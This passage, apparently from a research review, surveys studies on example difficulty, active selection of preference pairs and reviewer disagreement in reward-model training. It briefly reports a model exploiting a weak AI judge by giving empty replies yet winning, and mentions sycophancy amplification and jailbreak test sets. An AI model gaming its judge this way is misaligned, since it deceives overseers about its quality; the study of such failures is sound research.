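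Their own breakdown by difficulty is less encouraging. Reinforcement learning with human-marked steps and problems of every level raised accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. The test has about 260 hard problems, so the gain on those was seven more correct answers. Reinforcement learning on easy problems alone, without the step-checking reward model, had already produced five of those seven.

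### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, repeated the question with finer divisions. They measured difficulty with item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare exam questions. It gives each test-taker $j$ an ability $a_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$:

$$P(j \text{ answers } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j-b_i)}}$$

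This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a test-taker competing against a question. The test-takers were language models whose results were already public, at least 4,354 for each benchmark.

Kordi and colleagues split each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was large, some models did worse than before training. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered scores on easy ones. Training on any group made almost no difference to scores on ARC, a set of school science questions.

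Small groups make some of these results imprecise. MuSR, the smallest benchmark, has about 76 questions per group, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of 11 points. The pattern is more convincing on MMLU-Pro, which has about 1,200 questions per group. Models trained on its easiest group did well on neighbouring groups and poorly on the harder half.

The results of Kordi and colleagues conflict less with those of Hase and colleagues than they appear to, because the two groups use different baselines. If a model scores 60% with no training, 62% after training on hard examples and 61.6% after training on easy ones, the easy examples provide 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do, but add only 1.6 percentage points. Hase and colleagues would count this as strong transfer, while Kordi and colleagues would see almost no gain.

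They also define difficulty differently. Most of Hase and colleagues' measures describe what people find hard, and Kordi and colleagues found that such measures barely correlate with difficulty for models. In the MATH benchmark, for instance, the correlation for the number of reasoning steps is −0.08. Questions that are easy for people can therefore include many that are hard for models, which would help training carry over. This can't be the full explanation, since Hase and colleagues got similar results with one measure based on a model's loss. Difficulty for people is still the relevant measure for human review, because it determines which cases reviewers can label reliably.

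### How the amount of data changes the answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that much of the earlier disagreement comes from differences in training set size. They fine-tuned models on reference solutions to mathematics problems and measured difficulty by solution length. When there were few examples, removing the longest 10% of solutions improved accuracy. When there were many, removing the longest lowered accuracy and removing the shortest 10% improved it. The difficulty that worked best rose with the amount of data, and stronger models could use a wider range of difficulty.

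To explain the pattern, they split the loss on the test into parts:

$$R_{\text{test}} = \hat R_{\text{train}} + \underbrace{\big(R_{\text{train}} - \hat R_{\text{train}}\big)}_{\text{generalisation gap}} + \underbrace{\big(R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{train}}\big)}_{\text{extrapolation gap}}$$

$\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the training examples, $R_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on new examples from the same source, and $R_{\text{test}}$ is the loss on the test cases. Hard examples widen the generalisation gap ($R_{\text{train}} - \hat R_{\text{train}}$) because they take more data to learn, while easy examples widen the extrapolation gap ($R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{train}}$) because they are less like the cases in a hard test. The best difficulty minimises the sum of the two gaps.

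The researchers could see both gaps in artificial arithmetic problems because they could set the number of operations in each one. Models trained on easy problems got better at easy test problems and worse at hard ones. Models trained on a few thousand very hard problems got worse at every difficulty level, including very hard problems. With more training data, training on hard problems began to improve results on hard tests, while adding more easy problems helped little.

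Other factors besides the amount of data also matter. When the researchers trained a model on a third of each of three real datasets, medium problems worked best in the smallest dataset and easy problems worked best in the other two. The amount of data also doesn't resolve the dispute over preference pairs. On UltraFeedback, Qi and colleagues' hardest tenth is about 6,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues' easiest half is about 30,000. If the rule for mathematics held there, easy pairs should have worked better at the smaller size.

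Reinforcement learning can also benefit from harder problems than imitation does. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) used GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. Training on the problems the model most often got wrong produced the largest gains, up to 47%, and training on easy problems produced the smallest. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

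### Which differences explain the conflict

Several of the contradictions arise because the papers measure difficulty differently. Wibisono and colleagues also used GRPO and favoured easy pairs, but their hard pairs have two answers of similar quality. For Pikus and colleagues, a hard problem is one that the model usually fails, even if it has a clear right answer. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, found that explicit margins from a reward model often conflict with implied margins from the model in training. They combine the two to find pairs whose implied margin can still grow considerably. A pair with a wide explicit margin and a small implied one is a clear case that the model hasn't learned yet. It would count as easy by Wibisono and colleagues' measure and hard by Qi and colleagues' measure.

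Gao and colleagues' data support this distinction. When they sorted pairs by validation loss, the margins from ArmoRM and the gaps between GPT-4's ratings overlapped heavily across easy, medium and difficult pairs. But the measure can't explain why their results disagree with Qi and colleagues', because the two teams' formulas rank pairs identically. The results may differ because the teams used different scoring models. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on half of the same dataset, so a high loss can flag a label that contradicts the labels of similar pairs. Qi and colleagues' scoring model was trained on other preferences, so a small or negative margin can also flag a preference in the dataset that the model never learned. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

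Poor labels clearly cause some of the harm, as the World Cup example and the results on HH-RLHF show. They can't account for the whole conflict, because both groups used UltraFeedback, which gave them many of the same bad labels. Model size doesn't explain the conflict either, because small models can learn from hard pairs. Qi and colleagues' reward models had only 2 billion parameters, and they did better on all four datasets when trained on the hardest tenth of the pairs than on a random tenth.

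The choice of test matters more than either group's headline result suggests. Dropping hard pairs improved general chat but lowered mathematics scores. Keeping only hard pairs improved tricky chat comparisons and safety judgements but lowered reasoning scores. Either kind of selection can remove examples that would have helped on some later test, much as training on one difficulty level did in Kordi and colleagues' experiments. An average over many kinds of prompt hides these differences, and whether it rises or falls depends on the mix of prompts. The missing experiment would train the same model separately on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth and a random tenth of one dataset, and report the results for each kind of test case.

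### Tests on unseen edge cases

None of these studies tested a finished language model on new cases that reviewers dispute or that lie near the limit of a rule. Gao and colleagues relied mainly on ordinary prompts but also used Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, on which Selective DPO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 15.9% to 24.1%. But people can all prefer the same answer to a demanding request, such as a difficult programming task.

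Chat-Hard comes closest for reward models. Models trained on the hardest tenth of pairs scored 1.6 to 13.6 points higher there than models trained on a random tenth, which suggests that training on hard pairs can carry over to other hard pairs. But each comparison in Chat-Hard has one intended winner, so a reward model can do well without learning anything about disagreement. The questions that Hase, Sun, Kordi and their colleagues used have the same limitation, because each one is graded against an answer key.

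Accuracy would be a poor measure for disputed cases. If reviewers split evenly over a new version of the pet question, a reward model that predicts a 50% chance for each answer matches the votes exactly, but it would do no better than chance when scored against a single recorded winner. A fair test would collect several votes on each unseen case and compare the predicted probability with the share of reviewers who chose each answer.

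## Experiments on which cases people should review

The studies of easy and hard pairs started from pairs that someone had already judged. A developer who can have only some pairs reviewed has to choose among them before they are labelled. Validation loss can't guide that choice because computing it requires the labels. The developer has only the reward model's prediction for each pair and some estimate of how reliable that prediction is.

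In active selection, the developer uses these estimates to choose which cases go to reviewers. The reward model scores a pool of unlabelled pairs, a selection rule picks a batch, reviewers label it, and the developer retrains the model and repeats the cycle. The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pairs with predicted win rates closest to 50%. It would send the pet question to reviewers if the model gave the refusal a 52% chance of winning, but would probably skip it at 95%.

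### The Fisher information method

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, argue that a useful pair needs more than an uncertain outcome. The two answers should also differ a good deal from each other. Their method comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take. One round has five steps:

1. Draw 500 prompts with ten answers each. This gives 22,500 possible pairs, and a random 20,000 of them become the candidates.
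2. For each candidate pair $i$, use the current reward model to predict $\hat p_i$, the chance that the first answer wins. Take the model's features for the two answers and subtract one list from the other to get the difference $d_i$.
3. Compute the Fisher information that a batch $\mathcal{C}$ of pairs would provide:

$$\mathcal{I}(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \hat p_i (1-\hat p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

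4. Look for the batch that gives this matrix the largest determinant.
5. Collect labels for the batch, retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and start again.

Fisher information measured how much one vote on a single pair reveals about the margin. Here it measures how much a batch reveals about the weights in the reward model's last layer. Those weights help set the score of every answer, including answers no one reviewed.

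The factor $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ is largest for a tie, but the other factor grows with the difference between the answers. Suppose two answers differ in only one feature, which has a weight of 1, so the margin equals the difference. A pair with a margin of 0.2 then provides about 0.01 units of information about the weight, and a pair with a margin of 2 provides 0.42. The information peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time, and falls to 0.09 at a margin of 6. A vote measures the margin more precisely when the margin is 0.2 than when it is 2, but the feature difference is ten times larger in the second pair, so the same error in the margin causes a tenth of the error in the weight.

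A near tie can still be very informative if the answers are quite different and their advantages cancel out. The pet question may be an example, since the refusal does better on animal welfare and the list does better on answering the question. Two refusals that differ by a comma are a near tie too, but we would learn almost nothing from a vote between them. The formula therefore favours moderate margins over near ties between similar answers, but it doesn't rule out edge cases in which two considerations conflict.

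Varied pairs raise the determinant. In a model with two features, each with a weight of 1, two pairs that differ by 2 in only the first feature give a determinant of zero, because they give no information about the second weight. If one pair differs by 2 in only the first feature and the other by 2 in only the second, the determinant is about 0.18.

Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues calculate, for each pair, how much the determinant for the whole candidate pool would change if that pair counted slightly more. They then take the pairs with the largest effect. This shortcut scores each pair separately, so it can pick two near-duplicates that the exact method would avoid.

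One study compared eight rules for selecting which cases to label, using prompts from Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless and answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Public reward models supplied the labels in place of people. Each trained reward model was tested on how well it ranked 500 answers to a new prompt and how good its top choice was. The Fisher method and a variant that also counts information from earlier labels did best, and their results varied less between runs. Labelling smaller batches and retraining more often improved both.

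These results show that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold. Unlike a group of human reviewers, a reward model applies one scoring rule to every pair. The test prompts also came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the experiment measured in-distribution accuracy per label, not transfer to new kinds of case.

### Returning to near ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, think the Fisher approach spends labels on the wrong pairs. If the goal is to rank every pair in a pool correctly, a developer doesn't need a precise margin for a pair whose winner is already clear. Their simpler algorithm picks the pair $z$ with the largest value of

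$$D_t(z) - |\hat m_t(z)|$$

where $\hat m_t(z)$ is the estimated margin after $t$ labels and $D_t(z)$ is the uncertainty on either side of it. Suppose one pair has an estimated margin of 3, give or take 2, and another has a margin of 0.1, give or take 0.5. A rule that picks the widest uncertainty would choose the first pair, although its margin is almost certainly positive. Zhao and Jun's rule gives the first pair −1 and the second 0.4, so reviewers see the second.

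In principle, the new rule can need far fewer labels. In an example with $d$ unrelated pairs, one pair has a small margin $\epsilon$ and the rest have a margin of 1. A rule based on uncertainty alone needs a number of labels that grows like $d/\epsilon^2$, because it keeps selecting all the pairs until the small-margin pair is settled. The new rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 pairs with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would take 10,000 labels under the uncertainty rule and 200 under the new one.

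A more elaborate version of the algorithm comes with a guarantee. With a chosen high probability, it ranks every pair in the pool correctly, and the main term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\; \frac{\text{variance of the estimated margin of } z \text{ under } \lambda}{(\text{true margin of } z)^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a way of dividing the labels among the pairs. The variance depends on which other pairs reviewers judge, since those pairs may share features with $z$. Zhao and Jun also prove that, if the true margins aren't too large, no method with the same reliability can improve on this term by more than a constant factor. The guarantee covers only the pairs in the pool. It assumes that fixed features and one set of weights explain all the votes, and that reviewers can judge the same pair repeatedly.

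Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on human choices from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They trained only a linear score on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, choosing 50 pairs at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, scores trained on the pairs their rule chose ranked held-out pairs more accurately than scores trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other active methods. A version of the Fisher method did well early and then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the trained scores to pick the best of eight answers to new prompts, and two reward models judged the picks. The gain over the Fisher method was small, and some of the confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

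Another experiment with artificial data shows the danger of reviewing only near ties. The pool had 60 clear pairs that differed in many ways and 40 close pairs that nearly all depended on the same two considerations. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the close pairs and left the model uncertain about many of the clear ones. It did much worse than every other method, including random selection. Reviewing edge cases about a single policy question could have the same effect, because thousands of votes on when to refuse would barely change how the reward model scores, say, factual accuracy.

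Shen and colleagues try to estimate the weights well in every direction, while Zhao and Jun try to identify the winner correctly in every pair from a known pool. Shen and colleagues' goal seems more relevant to cases no one has reviewed, because a new case may depend on weights that the known pool hardly tests.

### Choosing pairs with a large gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), reports much larger savings from a rule that avoids near ties. For each prompt, 30 open language models from 12 families write an answer. Several small scoring networks then estimate each answer's reward, and the spread of their estimates shows how uncertain the reward is. The system chooses two answers and sends them to a judge, which is a large language model in these experiments. The judge scores each from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions,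 and the answer with the higher average wins.

Melikidze and colleagues introduce two selection rules. DeltaUCB picks the pair of answers with the largest plausible gap, by comparing an optimistic estimate for one with a pessimistic estimate for the other. DRTS draws two random scorings that fit the data so far, then takes the best answer under one and the worst under the other. They compared these with older rules by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset. The table shows the improvement in percentage points over the starting model. The language model column averages four tests, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. The last column shows results for a reward model on RewardBench 2.

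| Rule | Answers it pairs | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | The two with the least certain outcome | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that are likely to be good | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS | One likely to be good, one likely to be bad | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap | +12.0 | +33.9 |
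| DeltaQwen | One from a large Qwen model, one from a small one | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. This result is the basis for the claim that the method needs only a sixth of the data. Reward models gained less, needing about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection for language models came from AlpacaEval 2, the AI-judged test of general helpfulness.

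DeltaQwen involves no review. It assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model's answer is better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, yet it produced the best language model. For DPO on ordinary prompts, pairing a good answer with a bad one apparently matters more than a judge's opinion of the two. The reward model trained on the same pairs was by far the worst in the table, perhaps because the answers came from only two models. DeltaQwen also did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with two other training methods, while the new rules stayed near the top.

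The method reduces the number of labels needed, but it still requires generating 30 answers to every prompt. Every prompt in the pool also gets one comparison, so the method would choose which two answers to the pet question reviewers compare, but it wouldn't direct them to that question or any other disputed subject.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the model keeps writing new answers during training and a judge labels some of them. The active method first selects the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then picks the pairs of answers with the widest implied margins. The paper compared this method with choosing pairs at random, using four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples for each task. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general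 instruction following, and the judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

Success meant beating the model's own answers from before this stage, according to the same judge that had labelled the training pairs. These are the win rates in per cent with GPT-5 judges, averaged over repeated runs:

| Task | Judge | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 78.5 |
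| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4 | 49.1 |

Random selection beat active selection in all six comparisons. With GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, the model trained with active selection was no better than before training. Across all 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

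Oh and colleagues see preventing collapse as one possible use for active selection. In some runs with weak judges, the model learned to exploit the judge and lost general ability. One Gemma model ended up giving only empty replies, yet its win rate was above 70%. On the harmlessness task with the weakest judge, Gemma's accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 with active selection. But the protection was unreliable. With the same judge on UltraFeedback, Llama lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

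The conflict with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which also looks for wide margins, is most likely due to the different pools of answers. Thirty models of very different quality produce some excellent answers and some terrible ones, so a good rule can find many wide margins, while one small model's answers to the same prompt are much more alike. Another possible explanation is that Oh and colleagues used DPO's implied scores to find wide margins. Razin and colleagues found those scores less accurate than explicit ones on new pairs from the same source. No one has tested either explanation directly, and Oh and colleagues tried only one active method, on models far smaller than those that companies release.

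In the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, as in the other study, choosing the pairs with the least certain outcome produced a worse language model than choosing pairs at random. Uncertainty about the winner has therefore been a poor guide, on its own, to which pairs improve a finished model.

### Real reviewers and the limits of one scoring rule

A prediction of 50% can mean two things. The model may not have learned enough to know which answer reviewers prefer, or it may have learned that they split evenly. More labels help in the first case and not in the second. A rule called information gain tries to separate them. It takes several scoring rules $\theta$ that all fit the labels so far and computes

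$$H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid \theta, Q)\big]$$

for each possible comparison $Q$. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome, and $y$ is the reviewer's choice. The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the separate predictions. If one scoring rule gives the refusal a 95% chance and another gives it 5%, the average is 50% and the information gain is about 0.71 bits. If both give it 50%, the gain is zero, and the developer can save the money.

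Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, developed a fast way to find such scoring rules. Their method tracks uncertainty in only 200 combinations of a network's parameters and updates it after every label. They tested it mainly on simulated robots, with reward models far smaller than those used for language. A program generated the labels, which compared pairs of movements, from known rewards with a few errors mixed in. With 60 comparisons per task, choosing comparisons by information gain clearly beat choosing them at random for three of the five methods tested. For their own method, the advantage was small enough that it could be due to chance.

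Zhou and Biyik then repeated the test with crowd workers' preferences. None of the five methods predicted those preferences well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection. They think the likely reason is that their own method is designed to learn from one person, while the workers had different preferences. If half the workers value speed and half value smooth movement, a single scoring rule will fit neither group. Every new label can then look informative, because it contradicts some earlier one.

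They didn't test this explanation, for instance by training on one worker's labels at a time, and careless labels could produce the same result. Zhao and Jun did find gains on recorded human choices, so human labels don't always cancel the benefit of active selection. But the robot result is a reason for caution about experiments that replace reviewers with a reward model or a program, since this removes the disagreements that make many edge cases hard.

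### Expert labels for confusable advertisements

Google Research (2025) reported a much larger reduction in labelling on a different kind of task, in which experts labelled the advertisements that a model was most likely to confuse. A summary of the work (joejoe1313, 2025) reports that 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds, replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, and that a model with 3.25 billion parameters then agreed with experts 55–65% more than before.

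Those figures amount to a reduction of roughly 200 to 400 times. The 10,000 in the title refers to the largest savings in production systems. The gain in agreement is also relative, so it doesn't show how good the final model was. On a scale such as Cohen's kappa, a rise from 0.20 to 0.32 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.80 would both be 60% improvements.

According to the summary, the gain came from choosing cases near the model's decision boundary. The comparison can't establish that, because the researchers changed both the cases and the people who judged them. Random advertisements labelled by experts, or confusable ones labelled by crowd workers, might have produced much of the gain. The practical lesson for developers may be the same either way, since a few hundred cases are few enough for experts to discuss properly.

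This task is classification rather than preference training. The model assigns each advertisement to a category, and the experts' policy defines the right answer. An example near the boundary between categories therefore shows directly where that boundary is, which a vote between two answers doesn't. The result is most relevant to a narrower part of language model training, deciding whether a request falls under a rule. Even there, it concerns agreement on more advertisements and doesn't show what happens when the same policy is applied to a new kind of material.

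### What to record besides a choice

Even with better selection, each reviewer still gives a single choice, which is consistent with many rules. A developer can also change what reviewers compare. Shen and colleagues tried comparisons between answers to different prompts, for example asking whether a refusal to one request is better than an explanation given for another. Unlike ordinary comparisons, these put the scores for all prompts on one scale. In most of the experiments, these comparisons made learning more efficient under every selection rule, and the improvement was largest for uncertainty sampling. The labels came from a reward model, however, and people may find it hard to compare good answers to unrelated requests, such as a refusal and a recipe.

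Keeping a separate rating for each quality would preserve some of the reasons for a choice. The AI judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* rates four qualities of each answer, but the training pair records only which answer had the higher average. On the pet question, a refusal might score well on honesty and badly on following instructions, while the list does the reverse. If the averages are close, the training pair doesn't show the conflict that made the case hard. Recording which reviewer made each choice would also let a developer test Zhou and Biyik's explanation by checking whether the labels become predictable once each reviewer has a separate scoring rule.

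Reviewers can state a rule in words instead of leaving a model to infer it from examples, but a 2024 project on learning from verbal feedback, known as RLVF, found that models can apply such feedback too broadly. One of its examples was an instruction not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. When researchers only added such feedback to a model's prompt, the model also followed it in situations where it didn't apply. They instead had a language model generate examples of where the feedback applied and where it didn't, then trained the model to follow the feedback in the first group and keep its original behaviour in the second. For the pet question, a reviewer who writes "don't explain how to hurt animals" would therefore also need cases where the instruction doesn't apply, such as a vet's question about restraining a frightened dog.

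## Studies of disagreement among reviewers

Knowing who made each choice, and why, is most useful when reviewers choose different answers to the same prompt. They may disagree because someone made a mistake, because they want different things, or because some had no real preference. A majority label doesn't show which reason applies, but the reason affects what a model should do on cases no one reviewed.

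### Why reviewers choose different answers

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, is the source of the pet question. It examined individual votes from two datasets that had previously been available only with combined labels. In MultiPref, annotators compared the answers directly. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between the ratings. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference.

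By this definition, preferences diverge in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. The original public release of HelpSteer2 excludes pairs with high disagreement, so training on it leaves out many of the most divisive cases.

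The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list consistently. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
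| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to individual taste or unclear prompts rather than annotators' mistakes. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Annotators rarely disagreed about whether to refuse, and in MultiPref they disagreed far more often about how to refuse.

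The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears from the table. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators for their reasons. None of the ten causes is careless voting. Since most pairs of answers differ in length or format, a reader could find a sensible explanation even for a vote cast at random.

### How reward models treat divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. One type of model learned to predict the annotators' ratings. When it learned from combined labels in HelpSteer2, the average gap between its predicted ratings for the two answers was:

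| Annotators' judgements on the held-out pair | Gap in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Diverged | 1.22 |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |

Where annotators significantly preferred opposite answers, the model still favoured one of them 85% as strongly as on agreed pairs.

Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made the predictions milder but no better at identifying disputes. The gap between the two answers' scores fell from 1.57 to 0.68 on agreed HelpSteer2 pairs and from 0.86 to 0.34 on ties. For Bradley–Terry models, the AUROC for finding divided pairs changed only from 0.458 to 0.438 on MultiPref and from 0.482 to 0.489 on HelpSteer2, still no better than guessing. A model that gives each answer a single score has to use a small gap both for two equally good answers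 and for pairs on which people have strong but opposite preferences.

The score therefore doesn't show whether people would disagree about an unseen case. If the model has learned to favour refusals like the one in the pet question, it will also favour them on other prompts with similar features, including some where most reviewers would have agreed with the minority view on the pet question.

Even if a reward model learned the reviewers' vote shares exactly, the language model trained on it would not reproduce them, because optimisation amplifies the majority's lead just as it amplifies a bias towards sycophancy. If three-quarters of reviewers favour the refusal, the odds of refusing are 3 to 1 among reviewers. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, optimising with $\beta = 0.1$ raises those odds to $3^{10}$ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, in the trained model's answers.

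AI judges also hide disagreement among reviewers. Zhang and colleagues gave MultiPref pairs to a language model with a standard judging prompt. The model named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed on one, 73.8% of the pairs where they disagreed, and 42.6% of the pairs they agreed were tied. When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one response refused and the other complied, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who replaces several reviewers with one such judge will often get a definite label where the reviewers would have disagreed.

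### What one score learns from two groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns when votes depend on "hidden context", which is information missing from the model's input. This could be the reviewer's identity, income or reading of the instructions. Zhou and Biyik suspected that crowd workers' labels mixed different hidden contexts when active selection failed on them.

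The main theorem assumes unlimited votes, with every pair of answers compared equally often. Under those conditions, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that averages each answer's share of the votes against every other answer:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of reviewers who choose $a$ over $b$.

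Suppose the pet question has three answers: the refusal, the list of punishments, and a gentle answer that advises against hitting and suggests a light tug on the lead. Sixty of 100 reviewers rank the refusal first, the gentle answer second and the list last. The other 40 want a reply, so they rank the gentle answer first, the list second and the refusal last.

| Answer | Votes against the refusal | Votes against the gentle answer | Votes against the list | Borda count |
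|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| List | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives the gentle answer the highest score. Its fitted scores imply that 58% of reviewers prefer the gentle answer to the refusal, when 60% prefer the refusal. If the developer had left the list out, the model would have learned the correct 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda counting, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

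Many people would accept the gentle answer as a fair compromise, since no one ranks it last. But whether the model learns to prefer it to the refusal depends on how reviewers rank the list, which no one puts first, so a different set of comparisons could teach the model a different rule for new cases. The 60 reviewers could also exploit this by falsely ranking the list above the gentle answer, which would make the refusal win.

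Votes also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, 80% of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers usefulness by 1 unit for each high-income user and raises it by 20 for each low-income user. Average usefulness rises by 3.2 units, but 80% of votes go against the information, so it scores about 1.4 lower than other content. If low-income users gained only 2 units, including it would lower average usefulness by 0.4, but the votes would be the same.

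The paper proves that no method can recover average usefulness from choices alone in every such case. The learned ranking matches the average when hidden differences affect all answers in the same random way, but that condition fails when an answer matters a lot to one group and little to another.

### Predicting a range of rewards

A reward model can instead predict a range of scores for each answer. In the simplest version, each score follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that a reviewer prefers the first answer is

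$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the ratio into a probability.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which reviewers had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and hid which was which from the models. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the jailbreaks. For a model that predicted a range, the rate was 32.1% using the average score and 13.4% using a pessimistic score from the bottom 1% of the range. With the pessimistic score, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

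The jailbreaks came from a different source, so this tested unseen cases, though on reward models and not finished language models. Also, the hidden difference was between two sets of instructions, which may be easier to detect than a difference between people.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to use the ties and strengths of preference that annotators recorded. They treat a difference in reward of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. If two answers have the same mean reward and each has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts ties from about 92% of annotators. If each has a standard deviation of 1, it predicts ties from only 28% and significant preferences from 29%, split evenly between the two answers. In both cases, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

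This raised the AUROC for finding divided pairs in MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615 without lowering accuracy. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicted the spread of the 1–5 ratings reached 0.648, compared with 0.488 for the ordinary rating model. Detection is still weak. At 0.648, the model ranks a pair that reviewers agreed on as more divisive than one they disagreed on about a third of the time.

The held-out pairs came from the same datasets, but the researchers also applied the HelpSteer2 model to WildBench, a test set built from real users' requests. Among the 50 prompts the model rated most divisive, they found 21 where some answers complied and others refused, and 8 with unclear requests. WildBench's own AI judge preferred the complying answer in all 21. Disputes over whether to comply were rare in HelpSteer2, so this is evidence that the detector carries over to other kinds of dispute,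 but it is weak evidence without a count for the prompts rated less divisive.

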